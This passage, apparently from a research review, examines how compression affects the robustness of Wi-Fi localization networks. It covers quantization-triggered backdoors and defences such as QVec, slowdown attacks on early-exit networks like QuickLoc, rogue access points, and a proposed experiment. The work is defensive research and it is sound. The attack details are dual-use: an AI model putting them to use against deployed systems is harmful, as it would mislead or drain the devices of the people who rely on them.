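W is the original weights, Q(W) is the quantized weights, and α sets the size of the correction. The developer then quantizes W′. Suppose the quantization steps are 0.1 apart and α is 0.5. A weight of 0.34 would normally round to 0.3, but QVec moves it to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.31 moves to 0.315 and still rounds to 0.3. The correction reverses the rounding only for weights fairly close to the midpoint between two steps. Changing how those weights round is probably enough to break a fault that depends on many weights rounding as the attacker planned.

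Yang and colleagues compared QVec with EFRAP, which adjusts the rounding, and LAC, which corrects the activations. The table shows the percentage of the time that the backdoor still worked in MobileNetV2. The last column uses a harder set of images and a different attack, which came from work on language models.

| Defence | *Qu-ANTI-zation*, CIFAR-10, 8 bits | *Qu-ANTI-zation*, CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Other attack, Tiny-ImageNet, 4 bits |
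|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| EFRAP | 1.3 | 1.5 | 38.6 |
| LAC | 1.3 | 1.3 | 36.7 |
| QVec | 5.2 | 11.1 | 12.9 |

Yang and colleagues claim that QVec consistently reduces the attack's success rate to near zero. The rate fell from 98.24 to 0.14 percent for an 8-bit ResNet-18, but the results for MobileNetV2 were weaker. Even these results may be optimistic, because the published procedure picks the value of α that makes the attack least successful while keeping accuracy high enough. A real defender would not know the trigger and so could not measure the attack's success. *ReQOR* (2026), a defence for language models, more realistically requires the defender to fix all settings without seeing whether any attack succeeds. QVec also offers no protection against a tampered quantization tool.

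### QuickLoc and early exits

*QuickLoc* (Tiku, Kale and Pasricha, 2021) found that a network with one convolutional layer located 85 percent of fingerprints correctly. A network with three reached 95 percent but took up to eight times as long, so most fingerprints don't need the deeper network. QuickLoc adds an exit after each of the first two convolutional layers, where a small branch calculates a probability for each of 342 reference points. If the branch's confidence is high enough, the phone accepts its answer and skips the remaining layers.

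One measure of confidence is the difference between the two highest probabilities. With a threshold of 0.8, the network stops if those probabilities are 0.88 and 0.05, a difference of 0.83, but continues if they are 0.50 and 0.45, a difference of 0.05.

The best version used only the second exit. On a Samsung Galaxy S7, it ran in 42 percent less time and used 45 percent less energy than the same network without exits, with no loss of accuracy. These were the largest savings among the four phones tested. Battery life during continuous localization rose by 28 percent on the Galaxy S7 and by 5 to 15 percent on the others.

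A fingerprint that doesn't exit early takes more computation than it would in a network without exits, because the phone has also run the exit branch. Based on the layer sizes, a fingerprint that leaves at the second exit takes about 10.0 million multiply-accumulates, and one that doesn't takes about 65.8 million. The network without exits needs 62.3 million for every fingerprint. An attacker who kept a fingerprint from exiting early could therefore make the phone do more than six times as much arithmetic for it.

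### Inputs that keep a network running

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tested such attacks on image networks. An ordinary attack tries to cause a wrong answer, but a network that is confidently wrong still exits early. The slowdown attack instead makes the network rate all classes about equally likely at every exit. The table reports efficacy, a score that is close to 1 when most inputs exit very early and 0 when none do. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 3 percent of its range, equivalent to 3 dB in a fingerprint.

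| Network | No attack | Ordinary attack (a form of PGD) | Slowdown attack | One slowdown change reused on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| MobileNet | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The ordinary attack made the networks stop earlier. The slowdown attack removed nearly all the savings and also cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89 to 13 percent. A modified version kept accuracy at 81 percent with an efficacy of 0.02, so monitoring accuracy alone might not reveal the attack.

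In a localization network, a slowdown might be even harder to notice. An attacker could keep QuickLoc running just by making two neighbouring reference points about equally likely, and the final estimate might be wrong by only a metre. Malware that alters the phone's readings could adapt its changes to each fingerprint. A rogue access point can't tailor its changes as precisely, so the last column of the table is probably a better guide to its effect. An unfamiliar phone or a moved router could also make the network less confident and reduce the savings, even without an attacker.

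*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slower network does not necessarily make the system fail. The outcome depends on how much of the total time the network takes, how much delay the system can absorb, and what it does when an answer is late. On the Galaxy S7, losing QuickLoc's savings would multiply the network's running time by at least 1.7 and its energy use by at least 1.8. The user would hardly notice the delay, because a Wi-Fi scan takes 1.5 to 4 seconds and the network is meant to finish within tens of milliseconds. But battery life would be about 22 percent shorter than with working exits.

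The delay can matter more when a device runs the first layers and sends uncertain inputs to a server. In one such test, the attack raised the share of CIFAR-10 images sent to the server from 5 to 96 percent. Average response time rose about 20-fold, from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. The paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times instead compares the added delay with the attacker's computing time. In localization, a similar attack would send almost every fingerprint to the server, which would also weaken the main reason for running the network on the device.

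Adversarial training helped only partly. PGD training raised VGG-16's efficacy under the slowdown attack from 0.01 to 0.33, but on clean images it lowered efficacy from 0.77 to 0.61 and accuracy from 89 to 72 percent. Training the exits on slowdown examples alone preserved more of the savings but left the network more vulnerable to some ordinary attacks. A designer who wants early exits and resistance to false positions therefore has to test against both slowdown attacks and ordinary ones.

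### Checks on the finished model

Developers should run their tests on the compressed file that goes onto the device. A backdoor scan of the full-precision model can miss a backdoor that is dormant until compression, and a scan of the compressed model may also miss it. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) examines how quantization makes backdoor detectors less effective. Developers should also report accuracy and localization error for each reference point as well as on average, so that a fault at a single location is visible.

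The developer can also run the original and compressed networks on the same fingerprints and measure the distance between their estimates. Ordinary rounding should mostly move an estimate only slightly, perhaps to a neighbouring reference point. A jump across the building needs an explanation, even if average accuracy is good. The comparison should include attacked fingerprints and readings taken near rogue transmitters. Even then, the comparison can't rule out a backdoor, because the test set may not contain the trigger.

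It therefore matters where the network, its training data and the compression tool came from. A digital signature can confirm that a file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier was honest. An operator who has the building's fingerprints can avoid much of the risk by training the network from scratch, which takes far less computation for a small localization network than for a language model. Operators who buy a finished network, build on a pretrained one or use federated learning depend more on the other checks.

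Early-exit networks also need a limit on running time or energy. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a resource-intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. In QuickLoc, the layers after the second exit account for about 85 percent of the arithmetic in a full run, so the app should check the limit before running them. Discarding their answer afterward saves no time or energy. When the limit is reached, the app could return the early answer and mark it as uncertain, although an attacker might then trigger the limit to make positions less accurate.

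On a microcontroller, it may be simpler to leave out early exits. A small network without them does the same amount of arithmetic for every fingerprint. Exits would also save very little on a chip like the MAX78000, which uses far more energy idling than computing one estimate per second.

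## What has been tested on localization and other radio networks

To measure how compression affects a localization network's adversarial robustness, researchers would have to compress one network in steps and attack it at each step. A limited search of preprints for attacks on quantized or pruned fingerprinting networks found no study that did this. A second search, for work since 2025 on lightweight localization under attack, found only *Sec5GLoc*, which removes parts of its design to see what they contribute but doesn't compress a finished network. Neither search covered distilled localization networks or compressed CSI positioning, so such a study may exist.

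### What the localization studies measured

The table lists the main localization studies. Errors are means, except for the medians of Xiao and colleagues.

| Study | Network | Error without and with an attack | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, CHISEL | 171,209 parameters | 6.95 m, no attack tried | 7.29 m at 4 bits with 25% pruned |
| Suwannaphong and colleagues, 32-unit Mamba | 134 KB | F1 score of 70.0%, no attack tried | 61.3% after static quantization |
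| Wang and colleagues, AdvLoc | about 11 million parameters | 0.47 m, then 2.08 m under FGSM | none |
| Xiao and colleagues | fully connected, 112 inputs | 0.60 m, then 3.30 m | none |
| Gufran and colleagues, SENTINEL | 2,117,687 parameters | FGSM training cut the error under attack by 65% | smaller design, no before and after |
| Singampalli and colleagues, SAFELOC | 41,094 parameters | up to 4.38 m with poisoned training data | none |
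| *Sec5GLoc* | 1 ms per estimate on an ordinary processor | 0.58 m, then 0.81 m | none |
| Shifat and colleagues | decision trees, 40 inputs | under 2 m, much higher with half the access points malicious | none |

CHISEL and the Bristol networks went through compression without attacks, and the others faced attacks without compression.

Comparing a small network from one study with a large one from another can't fill this gap. AdvLoc has about five times as many parameters as SENTINEL and did worse under simulated attack, but the two also differ in structure, so the result doesn't show that smaller networks are more robust. Training can matter more than size or structure, as shown by two versions of SENTINEL that were the same size, one with adversarial training and one without.

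A network's final size also doesn't indicate how it was made small. In the digit experiments of Ye and colleagues, a network pruned from a larger one resisted attacks, but training one of the same size from scratch almost always failed. To isolate the effect of compression, a test has to start from one set of trained weights and change nothing except the compression.

The amount of compression also matters, and even image research has sometimes neglected it. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) cites an earlier experiment that found pruning improved adversarial robustness but didn't test how the result depended on the share of weights removed.

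### Compressed modulation classifiers

The closest evidence from radio comes from modulation classification, the task of working out how a transmitter has encoded data in a radio wave. Baishya and Manoj (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers*, used 220,000 simulated signals of 11 types, each made up of 256 numbers, with half for training and half for testing.

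They trained one copy of a network, VTCNN2, in the ordinary way and distilled another from a teacher with 10.07 million parameters. They then pruned the distilled copy. Almost all of its parameters are in one fully connected layer, and pruning set 96.5 percent of that layer's weights to zero. The pruning method looked for the sparsest weights that kept the layer's outputs close to the original ones.

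Baishya and Manoj then adversarially trained all three networks on a mixture of FGSM and PGD examples. To save computation, they kept the large layer fixed and trained only the other 126,000 parameters. The last two columns show each network's gain over the ordinary one, in percentage points, when the attack had as much power as the background noise.

| Network | Nonzero parameters | Clean accuracy before and after adversarial training (%) | Gain under PGD | Gain under FGSM |
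|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.83 million | 73.3, 67.0 | | |
| Distilled | 2.83 million | 78.0, 75.6 | about 20 | 15 |
| Distilled and pruned | about 0.22 million | 77.1, 73.4 | about 20 | 12 |

Baishya and Manoj conclude that their "optimized" networks are more robust than the unoptimized one. But the distilled network is the same size as the ordinary one, so its advantage comes from being trained with a teacher. They don't report how the teacher performs under attack, so their results don't show how much robustness was lost between the large network and the small one.

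The last two rows do isolate the effect of pruning. After adversarial training, the network with most of its weights removed scored 2 points lower than the unpruned one on clean data, about 3 points lower under FGSM and almost the same under PGD. This is encouraging, but it covers only one level of pruning. The adversarial training also came after the pruning, so the experiment doesn't show how pruning affects a network that is already robust.

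Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, compared two adversarially trained transformers for classifying radio signals, one with 801,675 parameters and one with 230,699. Under a PGD attack with a thousandth of the noise's power, the larger network was 86.3 percent accurate and the smaller one 78.8 percent. When the attack had a tenth of the noise's power, their accuracy fell to 63.1 and 50.8 percent.

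The gap therefore grew from 7.5 to 12.3 points. The weaker attack is so faint that most of the 7.5 points probably reflect a difference in ordinary accuracy, which leaves about 5 points for a difference in robustness. But the group trained the two networks separately, so the result compares two sizes of network, not one network before and after compression.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the small transformer to copy the large one's attention map on attacked signals. This map is the table of weights for how much each part of the signal influences the others. They report that this student resisted FGM (a relative of FGSM that limits the total change) and PGD better than students trained with ARD or adversarial training alone. A fingerprinting network could use this method only if both teacher and student had attention layers.

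Ordinary distillation can also fail to pass on a network's tolerance of new surroundings. *WhiteNet* (2026) describes a network that identifies overlapping Wi-Fi signals and four progressively smaller students. Matching the teacher's probabilities did not teach the students to cope with unfamiliar radio channels, because the probabilities don't indicate which features to ignore. Putting the students through a version of the teacher's own training remedied this. A localization student could lose its tolerance of moved routers in the same way, though this result is not evidence about resistance to attack.

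(The word "quantization" can mislead in this literature. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) examines a defence that replaces a signal's internal description with the nearest entry in a fixed list. That is different from storing the weights with fewer bits.)

These results are a limited guide to localization networks, which differ from modulation classifiers in several ways. Baishya and Manoj had 110,000 training signals, compared with about 300 fingerprints for a building path. Their attacks slightly change all 256 numbers, whereas an evil twin greatly changes one reading. The 11 signal types have no distances between them, so a loss of 3 percentage points can't be converted into metres.

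### Wi-Fi activity recognition

Networks that recognize what a person is doing from CSI are closer to CSI positioning, since both depend on how a building reflects Wi-Fi signals. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, attacked five kinds of network using the full weights. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against activity recognition, averaged over four attack strengths. The parameter counts are ranges because the networks' sizes depend on the dataset.

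| Network | Parameters (millions) | Laboratory data | Data from everyday buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 11.2 to 96.0 | 4.2 | 29.0 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 0.6 to 3.3 | 45.6 | 50.2 |
| BiLSTM, which reads the signal in time order | 0.9 to 11.9 | 33.3 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| TimeSformer, a transformer | 1.5 to 8.1 | 60.6 | 45.2 |

The paper concludes that simple networks resist attacks better than high-capacity ones. "Simple" can't mean small here, because the fully connected network has more parameters than LeNet or the transformer.

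Its low figure of 4.2 percent is also doubtful. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tried a universal attack too, which applies the same change to every input, and it succeeded against the fully connected network 34.3 percent of the time on the laboratory data. An attack that can change each input differently should succeed at least as often at about the same strength, since it could always use the universal change. But the averages and their spread imply that the per-input attack succeeded at most about 11 percent of the time at that strength. Gradient masking is a likely explanation, so the network may be much less robust than it appears.

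When the attacker's changes had to vary smoothly over time and between neighbouring subcarriers, as real radio signals do, the average success rate fell from 53.5 to 27.1 percent on the laboratory data and from 75.4 to 19.3 percent on the other dataset. Tests that attack stored localization data may also overstate the danger if they ignore what a transmitter can physically do.

The paper calls 8-bit conversion "practically mandatory" for the large fully connected network and says it may reduce robustness, but it doesn't compare the 8-bit and full-precision versions under attack. Even after conversion, the network would be too large for a microcontroller. The laboratory version would shrink from 42.76 MiB at 32 bits to about 10.7 MiB at 8 bits.

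### Using fewer access points

Using fewer inputs can also shrink a localization network. If the first layer has 64 units, going from 200 access points to 20 removes 11,520 weights, or about 11 KiB at 8 bits per weight. That is a useful saving on a chip with 64 KB of RAM, but using fewer access points may give each rogue access point more influence.

Suppose a network places a phone in a corridor by averaging one position guess per access point, and a rogue access point shifts its own guess by 40 m:

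| Access points used | Shift caused by one rogue | Shift caused by five rogues |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40/200 = 0.2 m | 1 m |
| 20 | 40/20 = 2 m | 10 m |

A test without an attacker may not reveal this. If ordinary guesses are independent and typically off by 10 m, the average of 200 is typically off by 10/√200 = 0.7 m. If a designer keeps only the 20 best access points, with guesses typically off by 3.2 m, the average is still off by 3.2/√20 = 0.7 m. The rogue's effect becomes ten times as large, but the error measured without an attacker stays the same.

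The increase depends on what the attacker knows. Someone who imitates one of the 200 access points at random has a 10 percent chance of picking one that the smaller network uses, so the average shift is still 0.2 m. But the app contains the list of the 20 access points that the network uses, and an attacker who extracts it can choose one of those.

Real networks don't weight access points equally. If a network already gave no weight to the 180 that the designer removes, removing them changes nothing. Many will also be out of range at any given spot. The tenfold increase is therefore closer to an upper limit for real networks than a forecast.

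No experiment covered here varies the number of access points and measures the effect on robustness. Shifat and colleagues came close by attacking a model that used only 40 of 620 access points, but they did not repeat the attacks with more inputs. They also set the number of malicious access points as a percentage, which obscures how many transmitters an attacker would need. Ten percent of 40 access points is four transmitters, while ten percent of 620 is 62, which is far harder to arrange.

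Their results suggest that a defence can work with 40 access points. The server detects the malicious ones, predicts what their readings should have been from the honest ones, and retrains the localization model. Even with half of the 40 malicious, this brought errors almost back to the level without an attack, though only against attackers who didn't try to hide. A wristband would also need a server to run this defence.

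In *Sec5GLoc*, a false signal at a single receiver raised the mean error by 40 percent. Researchers could test how the influence of one input changes with the number of inputs by training the same network on 200, 100, 50 and 20 access points and attacking each version with one to five rogue access points. The number of rogue access points, rather than their percentage, has to stay the same across versions.

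### The missing experiment

Lenka and Chakraborty's study is a good template for the compression half of the experiment. For Wi-Fi activity recognition, they built three kinds of network in nine sizes each, from 250 to 180,000 parameters, then applied pruning, quantization and weight clustering (storing similar weights as one shared value), alone and in combination. Recurrent networks, which read a signal step by step, lost much more accuracy than fully connected ones, so a localization experiment should include more than one type of network.

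A reasonable choice of networks would be the two fully connected ones from the earlier illustration, with 16,956 and 397,884 parameters, and a small one with depthwise separable layers. Each would be trained both ordinarily and adversarially, with five random starts for each kind of training, which makes 30 starting networks per building.

Each starting network would be tested in six versions: at 32, 8 and 4 bits, and with 50, 75 and 90 percent of its weights removed. That makes 900 versions across five buildings. In addition to these, the study would test distilled students and control networks trained at the small sizes from the start. Retraining after compression should be a separate condition, because it can change robustness by itself.

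**Attacks on the integer model.** The test would run the same attacks on every version, with the same number of attempts. These would include PGD adapted to the rounding, attacks transferred from the full-precision original, and a search that uses no gradients. Some attacks would change every reading by up to 10 dB, and others would replace one to five readings. The result for each fingerprint would be the largest error that any attack causes in the compiled model.

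The RSSRogueLoc recordings of real rogue access points allow a fair comparison because researchers can feed the same fingerprints to every version of a network. Nobody tuned those access points to mislead a particular network, so further recordings should use evil twins whose positions and power researchers have chosen knowing the network's weights.

The networks should be trained once on data from a single phone and once on data from several, then tested on phones that are in neither training set. Results for each phone, with and without rogue transmitters, would show whether a version of the network performs badly because of the attack or just because of the phone.

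**Mean and worst-case error.** Compression can raise the error even without an attack, so the researchers should calculate the extra damage separately:

extra damage = (attacked error − clean error, compressed) − (attacked error − clean error, original)

Suppose an attack raises the original network's mean error from 2.0 to 5.0 m and the compressed network's from 2.3 to 6.3 m. Under attack, the compressed network's error is 1.3 m higher than the original's. Of that, 0.3 m is accuracy lost to compression even without an attack, and 1.0 m is extra damage from the attack. The errors under attack still need to be reported, because an attack can add only a little error to a network that is already very inaccurate.

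The maximum error depends on a single fingerprint, so it can change a lot between two random starts. Reporting the 95th-percentile error alongside it would give a steadier comparison. The maximum still matters when the system is locating a patient or a robot, and the researchers should record where in the building it occurs and which access points the attack used.
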